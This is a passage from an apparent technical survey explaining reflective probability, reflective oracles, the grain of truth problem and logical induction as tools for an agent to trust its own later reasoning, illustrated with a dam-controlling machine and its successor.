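This is enough to deal with G. If P(G) were below one half, the machine would be certain of that and P(G) would be 1, as before. If P(G) were above one half, P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly one half. The principle covers only intervals whose endpoints lie strictly on either side of the true value, so it doesn't determine the machine's answer to whether P(G) is below one half, and the machine gives that even odds. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example of the statement "you assign this statement a probability less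 than 30%". Such an agent would be about 30% confident that its probability for the statement is slightly under 0.3 and 70% confident that it is slightly over. It would be certain that the probability is above 0.2999.

Disposing of one paradox does not show that the principle is consistent, since it makes infinitely many demands at once. The proof that some distribution meets them all uses a fixed-point theorem. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* gives a sketch:

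1. Take a theory such as ZFC and add a symbol for the agent's probabilities. Consider all coherent distributions that give every axiom a probability of 1.
2. For any such distribution P, list every true statement of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b".
3. Let f(P) be the set of distributions that are certain of everything on P's list. This set is never empty, because we can interpret the new symbol as standing for P, which makes the whole list true.
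4. P satisfies the reflection principle if P itself belongs to f(P).

The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P) under three conditions. First, the space of distributions must be convex and compact, which means roughly that it contains all averages and limits of its members. Second, each set f(P) must be convex. Third, if distributions P₁, P₂, ... approach P, and members of f(P₁), f(P₂), ... approach Q, then Q must belong to f(P).

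The open intervals ensure that this last condition holds. Suppose P gives a storm a probability of 0.6. The distributions approaching P eventually give it a probability between 0.59 and 0.61, so the members of their sets eventually assign probability 1 to the statement that the storm's probability lies in this range, and so does Q. The argument would fail if the lists contained exact values, because a sequence of probabilities can approach 0.6 without reaching it.

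### What the agent still gets wrong about itself

The 2013 paper concludes that Tarski's theorem is in some sense an artefact of demanding infinite precision. But its distribution has defects that matter for an agent that must rely on its later selves.

One is that the proof does not show how to compute the distribution. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason not to regard the Löbian obstacle as resolved, and he also wanted to see a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses the theory. (Logical inductors, which the next section covers, are computable and learn their own probabilities with an error that shrinks over time.)

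The distribution also assigns probability 1 to a false sentence. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for H is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, the machine would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, which makes H false.

By the reflection principle, the machine is also certain that this same probability is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number is above all of these and below 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this sentence to prove that every coherent distribution satisfying the principle gives zero probability to the standard theories of arithmetic, those true of the ordinary whole numbers. Such a distribution gives all its probability to theories with nonstandard numbers, which also appeared in the procrastination paradox. The result assumes that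 the probabilities of infinitely many incompatible possibilities can be added up. If we require this only for finitely many, a distribution over standard theories can satisfy a version of the principle.

The error is harmless for a single probability, because anyone can read the machine's "below 1" as "1 or less", which is always correct. But the machine cannot make that correction itself, and its trust in its later selves may depend on a nonstandard number of steps. Researchers have also found a probabilistic form of the procrastination paradox.

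The machine also fails to recognise that it satisfies the principle. Let R be the statement "my probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle for every sentence". The machine can follow the short argument that P(H) is 1, so it can prove that if R is true, then its probability for H is 1 and so H is false. But it gives H a probability of 1, so it must give R a probability of 0.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves this result in general. The goal had been to build an agent that gave its own reflection principle at least a small probability, since it could then have raised that probability by conditioning on the principle. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, but it does not disprove it either. The machine at the dam, by contrast, would be certain that the general principle fails, even though every particular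 instance of it holds. The result leaves open whether an agent could believe a weaker principle.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities in place of proofs

Despite these defects, replacing proofs with probabilities removes the Löbian obstacle in its original form, as Armstrong noticed. If "S proves φ" becomes "my probability for φ is at least 0.99", the counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that a machine certain of "if my probability for φ is at least 0.99, then φ" is also certain of φ.

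This is false when φ is 0 = 1. The machine's probability for 0 = 1 is 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below 0.99. A conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, so the machine is certain of "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1". Yet it remains certain that 0 ≠ 1. The same counterexample works for any consistent system that can prove that it gives each theorem a probability close to 1 and that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

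The ten-line derivation of Löb's theorem breaks down at line 5, which requires that if ψ is provable, it is provable that ψ is provable. An agent whose probability for ψ is at least 0.99 can be certain only that this probability is above some slightly lower number, such as 0.9899. The gap can be arbitrarily small but not zero. We can still derive something like line 7, "if my probability for ψ is at least t, then φ", but t is now slightly higher than the threshold in ψ itself. Line 7 is therefore no longer equivalent to ψ, so line 8 does not follow.

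*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that methods of cooperation based on Löb's theorem do not carry over directly to agents that use probabilities.

However, the machine in the counterexample accepts the conditional about 0 = 1 only because it is certain that it doesn't believe 0 = 1. The machine is not certain that gate 3 is safe whenever it gives that claim a probability of at least 0.99, and it shouldn't be, because a well-calibrated agent is sometimes wrong about claims to which it gives a probability of 0.99. To rely on its successor's forecasts, the machine should adjust its own probabilities to match them. For example, when it learns that the successor gives a storm a probability of 0.7, it should move its own probability to about 0.7. The failure of Löb's theorem allows this kind of trust but doesn't guarantee it.

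### Reflective oracles

The 2013 principle concerns beliefs and does not include a rule for choosing actions. It gives little guidance about an action that the machine is certain it will not take, because the principle need not hold conditional on an event of probability 0. Interacting with other agents adds a further problem, because what an agent should do may depend on what the others predict it will do.

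The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever. No cleverer method would let both predict correctly either. If the matcher will play heads and the mismatcher foresees this, the mismatcher plays tails. But if the matcher foresees that, it plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it will play heads.

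Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, but it treats players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of the agent's environment, like rocks or clouds. They used an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop, is not enough because it cannot in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle themselves.

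A reflective oracle answers queries about programs that may consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must meet two conditions:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

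If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. Each call is independent, so repeating a query can produce a different answer.

This freedom lets the oracle handle a version of the liar paradox. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and q would be 1, a contradiction. If q were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and q would be 0, also a contradiction. So q is one half, and M outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that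 a single oracle can meet the conditions for all queries at once.

### Matching pennies between two agents with an oracle

An agent can choose between two actions with a single query. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

*½ × (1 + expected payoff of heads − expected payoff of tails)*

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when heads is better, so the agent queries the oracle about whether it is above one half. The agent plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if the answer is 0. E works out the payoffs by running the other player's program, which also makes just one call to the oracle and then stops, so neither program runs forever.

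Now let both players of matching pennies work this way. The matcher plays heads with probability x and the mismatcher plays heads with probability y. The matcher's expected payoff is y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability ½ × (1 + y − (1 − y)) = y. The mismatcher wins with heads when the matcher plays tails, so its own version of E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle's conditions then require the following:

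- The matcher always plays heads if y is above one half, and always plays tails if y is below one half.
- The mismatcher always plays tails if x is above one half, and always plays heads if x is below one half.

If x were above one half, y would be 0, and then x would have to be 0. If x were below one half, y would be 1, and then x would have to be 1. So x must be one half. By the first condition, y must then be one half too, since otherwise the matcher would always make the same choice. Both players therefore randomise evenly. Neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin, so the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

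These odds are the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that in any game between agents of this kind, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions for the queries they make.

A game with several equilibria has a reflective oracle for each one. If two dam controllers need to choose the same radio channel, they both choose channel 1 under one oracle and channel 2 under another. The theorem explains how the agents can predict one another without contradiction, but whoever supplies the oracle determines which equilibrium they reach.

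The agents also follow causal decision theory, which here means that each compares its actions while holding the other's behaviour fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Such agents defect in a single round, even against an exact copy. A later section discusses decision rules that treat these cases differently.

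### The grain of truth problem

In matching pennies, each agent had the other's source code, but more often an agent has to learn how others behave by watching them. Suppose two controllers run dams on the same river and each has to anticipate the other's water releases. Each begins with a prior, a probability for every strategy that it thinks the other might follow, and updates it each day.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two players in an infinitely repeated game who each play the best response to their beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. They called the required positive probability a grain of truth.

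Priors with this property are hard to find. Each player's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, so the set of strategies the players consider has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect first, which is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates once and then copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside the set.

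Letting players consider all computable strategies also fails. A computable opponent could run any computable predictor and then do the opposite of the prediction. A player that can learn to predict every computable strategy must therefore be uncomputable, so its strategy is not among those its opponent considers.

Leike and colleagues' set contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out, including all the computable ones. Such a program can also calculate a weighted average of all these strategies' predictions. Some of the programs never produce an output, which would leave gaps in the average, but the oracle fills each gap with a consistent probability. The program calculating the average can then use further oracle queries to find the best response to it. Since a program with a reflective oracle can carry out that response, the response belongs to the set.

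Reflective oracles are less powerful than this may suggest. Leike and colleagues show that one of them is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can print a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right value. At stage k, the program considers only the first k queries, runs each program for at most k steps, and rounds the oracle's probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It discards any set of answers that already violates the conditions and looks for ways to extend the rest. Nobody can tell in general when the guesses have stopped changing. The oracle cannot decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because its random answers hide the information needed to tell.

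The controllers face another problem if they must also learn how the river works. A controller that wrongly believes opening gate 3 would ruin the dam will never open it, and so will never discover its mistake. Its behaviour is the best response to its beliefs, but can remain poor forever even if its prior contains a grain of truth. Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a time as if it were true, and then picks again. Because the agent can pick any hypothesis with positive probability, it explores enough to learn. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even one they do not know at the start.

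In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, state that the 2016 version of this result did not fully formulate or solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 version relied on Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had assumed players who maximise expected utility. The new paper proves convergence for expected-utility maximisers when the game is known and repeated, and for Thompson samplers when the game is unknown. It also shows that all the strategies involved are limit-computable.

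These results still require every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Two controllers built by different engineers would have no obvious way to arrive at the same solution.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

Hutter's AIXI is the best-known model of an agent that can learn almost any environment. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of these environments contains another AIXI. An AIXI agent with a reflective oracle can consider environments that contain other agents like itself.

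AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. It plans by considering every course of action it could take and every result that could follow. A self-predictive agent instead predicts its later actions as it would any other event, and uses that prediction to choose only its present action. It then needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its own strategy must be among those it considers possible.

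Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct an agent of this kind whose beliefs about its own strategy are consistent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles, and a variant called the reflective universal inductor, to solve a version of the grain of truth problem. It cites a similar result for Self-AIXI, a self-predicting form of AIXI.

### Why foresight is not trust

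None of these agents satisfies the Vingean principle, because each can use the oracle to calculate the probability of another agent's particular actions. Suppose the machine at the dam and its successor both have a reflective oracle. The machine can query whether the probability that the successor will open gate 3 tomorrow is greater than one half. If the answer is yes, it can test three quarters next, and if no, one quarter. Each query halves the remaining range, so the machine can find the probability to any desired accuracy. The same method gives the probability that the town floods under the successor's control.

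The machine therefore doesn't need any general grounds for relying on the successor, because it can look up the probability of each action the successor might take. The successor may have more gauges, but it can't be a better reasoner, since the machine can ask the same oracle the same questions. The machine can't predict only the oracle's random choices, and the successor can't predict them either.

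Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power. They use perfect reasoners to separate the difficulties caused by that limit from those caused by being part of the world one reasons about. With reflective oracles, perfect reasoners can model one another without contradiction. A real controller could at best run the limit-computable approximation, whose answers might still change after the gates have opened, so it has to decide using probabilities for calculations it has not finished.

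## Assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved

An agent that acts only on proofs treats all unproved statements alike, because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes, it either proves a statement within its budget or does not. Mathematicians are more confident of some unproved statements than of others. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, many people became more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which remained unproved. Standard probability theory cannot be used to work out how much their confidence should have risen, because it assumes logical omniscience.

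In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed demanding coherence only between statements whose connection the reasoner has already proved. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before such a proof is found. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues addressed this question in *Logical Induction* (2016) with a single condition on how a reasoner's probabilities change over time, a weaker version of the Dutch book condition from the first section.

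### Sentences as shares

A reasoner's probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic can be treated as prices in a market that sells shares in every sentence. A share in φ pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the share's price that day, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price.

A separate deductive process outputs theorems. On day n, for example, its list might contain everything that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. The list grows every day and eventually includes every theorem, but theorems that have only long proofs appear late.

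Each trader is a program that writes a set of orders every day, whose sizes may depend on current and past prices. It must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ + 5. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. This continuity will matter when the sentences are about the market itself.

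We also need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. An assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence is plausible on day n if it makes all theorems published by then true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Under each plausible assignment, a trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all assignments plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

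The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, and the process then publishes "φ or ψ". The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

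The criterion allows a logical inductor to lose a finite amount of money to a bookmaker who has computed more digits of π, but not to lose an unlimited amount to any strategy that runs in polynomial time.

### Mispriced digits of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the A(n)th digit of π is 7", where A grows so fast that the deductive process reaches each digit long after day n. Assume that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which sevens are more common or less common than that. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence of sentences pseudorandom.

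Now suppose the market prices φₙ at 4 cents on every day n. A trader buys one share, waits for the process to publish the digit that settles it, then buys a share in the sentence for the current day, and so on. After 1,000 purchases it has spent $40, and about 100 of its shares have paid a dollar each, so it has gained about $60. After 10,000 purchases it has gained about $600. It never holds more than one unsettled share. An unlucky run at the start could put it into debt, but the debt has a limit because the proportion of sevens approaches one in ten, so the trader exploits the market.

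If the price were 15 cents, a trader could sell instead, taking in $150 for every 1,000 shares and paying out about $100. The same reasoning applies to any price that keeps differing from 10 cents by at least some fixed amount. In a logical inductor, Pₙ(φₙ) must therefore approach 0.1. Once the process publishes a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to 0 or 1.

The real trader needs a continuous rule. For example, it might buy a whole share at 6 cents or less, none at 8 cents or more, and a fraction in between, such as half a share at 7 cents.

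### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It is not obvious that any market can satisfy the criterion, since there are infinitely many traders and each reacts to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can, by giving an algorithm:

1. **List the traders.** Go through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Stop each program at its limit, and if it has not produced a valid order by then, treat it as making no trade. The list includes every efficient trader. Trader number k joins the market on day k.
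2. **Cap their budgets.** Make a copy of each trader for every budget b of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down the copy's orders whenever they could otherwise leave it more than b dollars in debt under some plausible assignment.
3. **Combine them.** Multiply the orders of each copy by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and add them all up. The result is one large trader, the trading firm.
4. **Set the prices.** Find prices for day n at which the firm's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

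The last step applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the firm would order at the current prices, counting sales as negative. It then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm places no net order for any sentence priced strictly between 0 and 1. It buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. A program can find fractions close enough to these prices by searching.

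The firm's gains therefore add up to less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ..., which is one dollar. Suppose that some efficient trader exploited the market. One of its capped copies would do so too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. All the other copies together can cost the firm at most $2, so the firm's gains would also have no limit, which contradicts the one-dollar limit.

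The example of π shows how prices improve. Suppose only two traders, with equal weights, trade on the digits. One is the buyer described above. The other is a seller with $20, which sells a whole share at 6 cents or more, none at 2 cents or less, and a fraction in between. Their orders cancel at 6 cents, so that is the price. Over 500 shares the seller takes in $30 and pays out about $50, which uses up its money. As its money runs out, the cap shrinks its orders. When it can sell only half a share, the orders cancel at 7 cents, and when it can sell only a tenth of a share, they cancel at 7.8 cents. The price approaches 8 cents, where this buyer stops buying. The list also contains buyers that stop at 9 cents, at 9.9 cents and so on, and they push the price further towards 10 cents.

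### Learning ahead of the proofs

Every logical inductor has the following properties. The theorems concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... in which a program can write down φₙ in polynomial time, though deciding whether φₙ is true may take far longer. The arrow → means "approaches as n grows".

The first theorem is about learning on time:

*If every φₙ is a theorem, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1. If every φₙ is refutable, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.*

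Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program proves that its nth output is 0, 1 or 2, but this might take until day 2ⁿ. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the statement about the nth output a probability near 1 by day n. If it did not, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares in these statements and waiting for them to pay. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

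A cruder method could give every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proves it and 1 afterwards. Its probabilities for theorems would also end up at 1, but only after the theorems were proved.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related. Suppose nobody can predict which of the three outputs the program will produce. The inductor's day-n probabilities for "the nth output is 0", "the nth output is 1" and "the nth output is 2" still add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. A trader can enforce this without predicting the output, by buying one share of each when the total is too low and selling one of each when it is too high.

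If a reasoner is calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. The theorem applies to a sequence in which every φₙ is provable or refutable, and to two fractions a < b. Day n counts fully if Pₙ(φₙ) is well inside the interval from a to b, partly if it is just inside, and not at all otherwise.

*If the total count is infinite, and the proportion of true sentences among the counted days approaches a limit, that limit lies between a and b. If the proportion has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value between a and b infinitely often.*

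The second case can happen. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true if a particular distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A sensible reasoner gives each sentence a probability of one half. But near the end of a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences it has given that probability are true, and after the next false group, nearly all are false. The reasoner looks badly calibrated on most days, even though it could not have done better.

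Calibration alone is also easy to fake, because a reasoner can give a probability of 80% to a few certainties to make up for bad guesses. A stronger theorem rules this out for any infinite selection of days that a trader could make by a continuous rule based on the prices. The average difference between price and truth on the selected days keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, so if it has a limit, that limit is zero. If a polynomial-time program can also determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up, the average difference converges to zero.

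### Confidence in its own axioms

Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor that learns from its theorems can become confident of something close to it:

*If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then for every computable function f, Pₙ("Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1.*

The function f can grow arbitrarily fast, as long as it is computable. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because for each n, Peano Arithmetic can prove the statement by checking every proof up to the given length. The statements therefore form a sequence of theorems that are quick to write down but slow to prove, so the result follows from the theorem on timely learning.

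The price of "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", with no limit on the length of proofs, approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, as does the price of every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If the price of such a sentence approached 0, a trader could buy one share at under 50 cents, another at under 25 cents, a third at under 12.5 cents and so on, spending at most a dollar in total on an unlimited number of shares. Since the process never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible assignment in which all the shares pay.

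The inductor learns to trust other consistent theories in the same limited way, including stronger ones such as ZFC. Given a sequence of inconsistent theories that are quick to describe, the probability it assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long. So it doesn't just assume that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction.

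### Knowing its own prices

Because a program computes the prices, sentences of arithmetic can describe them, and traders can bet on those sentences. The theorem on introspection takes a sequence φₙ, bounds aₙ and bₙ that a trader could calculate continuously from the prices, and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. It guarantees that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

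- *if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;*
- *if Pₙ(φₙ) lies below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.*

A logical inductor eventually assigns accurate probabilities to statements about whether its current probabilities are above or below a given boundary, except when they are very close to it. Unlike the 2013 distribution, a logical inductor is computable, but it makes these small errors.

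Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, a share of χₙ is worth a dollar and traders should buy. If the price is 80 cents or more, a share is worthless and they should sell. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would leave the market without a stable price.

The continuity requirement excludes that trader. If a permitted trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. A trader with a continuous rule in effect reads prices with limited precision, so it cannot act on an arbitrarily small difference between the price and 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.8. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. They suspect that other reasoners with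 limited computing power could also use continuity to avoid such paradoxes. The open intervals of the 2013 principle and a reflective oracle's freedom to choose its answer at the threshold avoid paradox in a similar way.

### Trusting its later prices

A logical inductor also has beliefs about its future prices. Let f(n) be a later day than n, where f is a function that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). Write Eₙ for the market's expectation on day n of a quantity between 0 and 1, which one obtains by averaging the prices of "the quantity exceeds 0", "the quantity exceeds 1/n", "the quantity exceeds 2/n" and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Then:

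*The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)) approaches zero.*

So if the inductor expects further thought to raise its probability for a claim from 0.4 to 0.6, it learns to assign 0.6 today.

The theorem on self-trust is stronger. Let pₙ be thresholds that a trader could calculate continuously from the prices, and let δₙ again be an efficiently computable positive margin. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, rises linearly as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 above that. Let t be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

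*Eₙ(t × w) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(w), apart from an error that approaches zero.*

Suppose φₙ is "flood simulation n ends with the town dry", and the machine at the dam is a logical inductor that cannot finish the simulation today. It gives φₙ a probability of 0.4. It also gives a probability of 0.2 that, after another month of computing, its probability for φₙ will be clearly above 0.95. By the theorem, ignoring the small error, its current probability that this happens and the town stays dry must be at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. So even before the month of computing, its probability for φₙ conditional on that later rise is at least 0.19 / 0.2 = 0.95.

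The theorem guarantees less when the machine assigns a very low probability to its later probability passing the threshold. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, and the permitted error can be larger than either side.

The theorem would be false if it used a sharp threshold instead of the gradual weight. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so on that condition the inductor should give φₙ a probability near 0, despite its own later price. The gradual weight allows this exception because it gives little or no weight to later prices just above the threshold.

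This is a probabilistic counterpart of the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for agents that rely on proofs. The machine can be generally confident in its later conclusions before it reaches them. But the theorem covers only the machine's own later probabilities, not those of a successor that runs a different algorithm, and it does not determine which gate the machine should open. A later section describes decision rules that use logical inductors.

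### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set every price on day 23 to zero, or even replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite time. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the prices on any particular day are good. If the machine must decide about gate 3 by day 100, its probability that day could be poor even though it is a logical inductor.

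We also cannot calculate, in general, how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the sentence's price would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the prices. If there is a proof, the search finds it. If there is none, the price approaches some number below 1, such as 0.97. At some point after the day named for a margin of 0.01, the price is then more than 0.01 below 1, which shows that the sentence is not a theorem. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can name these days.

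The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set prices, it searches through lists of fractions and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. Just 50 sentences have about 10¹⁵ combinations. The algorithm cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning.

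A further problem is that the prices the market approaches in the limit, written P∞, do not satisfy the criterion that led to them. These prices exist and are coherent, which Garrabrant and colleagues take as the justification for treating the market's prices as probabilities. But the criterion applies only to prices that a program can compute, and no program can compute P∞. If one could, we could use it to build a complete and consistent extension of Peano Arithmetic by going through all sentences and accepting either each sentence or its negation, always choosing one that has positive probability given those already accepted. Gödel's work shows that no program can produce such an extension.

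This is awkward if P∞ is the ideal that the daily prices approximate, because the ideal then fails a test of good reasoning that its approximations pass. In ordinary probability theory, by contrast, the ideal reasoner meets the standard of coherence. But nobody will ever hold the limiting beliefs, and one can read the criterion as a standard for the process of revising beliefs rather than for any final state. The theorem about the three outputs supports this reading because it shows, without appealing to the limit, that the daily prices become approximately coherent.

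In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees every instance of a universal statement confirmed should become certain of the statement. A logical inductor's limiting prices do not meet this condition. For example, the inductor gets more and more evidence that particular proofs do not end in a contradiction, but its probability that Peano Arithmetic is consistent stays below a fixed number less than 1. No algorithm can meet Gaifman's condition if its probabilities are computable at each stage and coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

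### Heuristic estimators

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a different way to handle unfinished calculations, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). An argument can be a proof, a partial calculation, or a reason for treating two quantities as independent. The estimate changes only when someone supplies another argument.

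*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) asks what an ideal estimator should expect of its own estimates. Its main proposal, iterated estimation, applies to every expression Y and every set Π′ contained in Π:

*G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)*

An estimator's present estimate should equal the estimate it expects to have after seeing more arguments. Let Y be the number of sevens among 200 distant digits of π. With no arguments, the estimate is 20. Suppose one argument computes the first digit and finds a 7, which raises the estimate to 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. A second argument would compute the next digit. If that digit is a 7, the estimate becomes 21.8, and otherwise it becomes 20.8. The average of these, weighted by their chances of one in ten and nine in ten, is 20.9, which equals the estimate before the second argument.

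The second proposal, error orthogonality, adds that the estimator should not be able to predict its errors from its other estimates. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π:

*G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0*

If the estimator could tell that its estimates of Y were usually too low when its estimate of X was high, it should already have raised them. Logical inductors have counterparts of both iterated estimation and error orthogonality. The first is the theorem that today's price approaches the expected later price. Another theorem extends this to quantities multiplied by a weight that depends on later prices, much as error orthogonality multiplies an error by another estimate. A logical inductor satisfies these laws only approximately, with errors that shrink over time, while an ideal heuristic estimator would satisfy them exactly for every expression and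 every set of arguments. The ideal estimator would therefore provide a guarantee about a particular estimate made today, which logical induction does not.

Löb's theorem seems not to prevent this kind of self-trust, because iterated estimation only compares one estimate with another and does not require any estimate to be correct. For example, let Y be 1 if the estimator's value for Y without any arguments is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If that value is 0.3, then Y is 1, and an argument that carries out the calculation raises the estimate to 1. The law requires only that, before being given the argument, the estimator expected its later estimate to be 0.3 on average, and it allows that expectation to be wrong.

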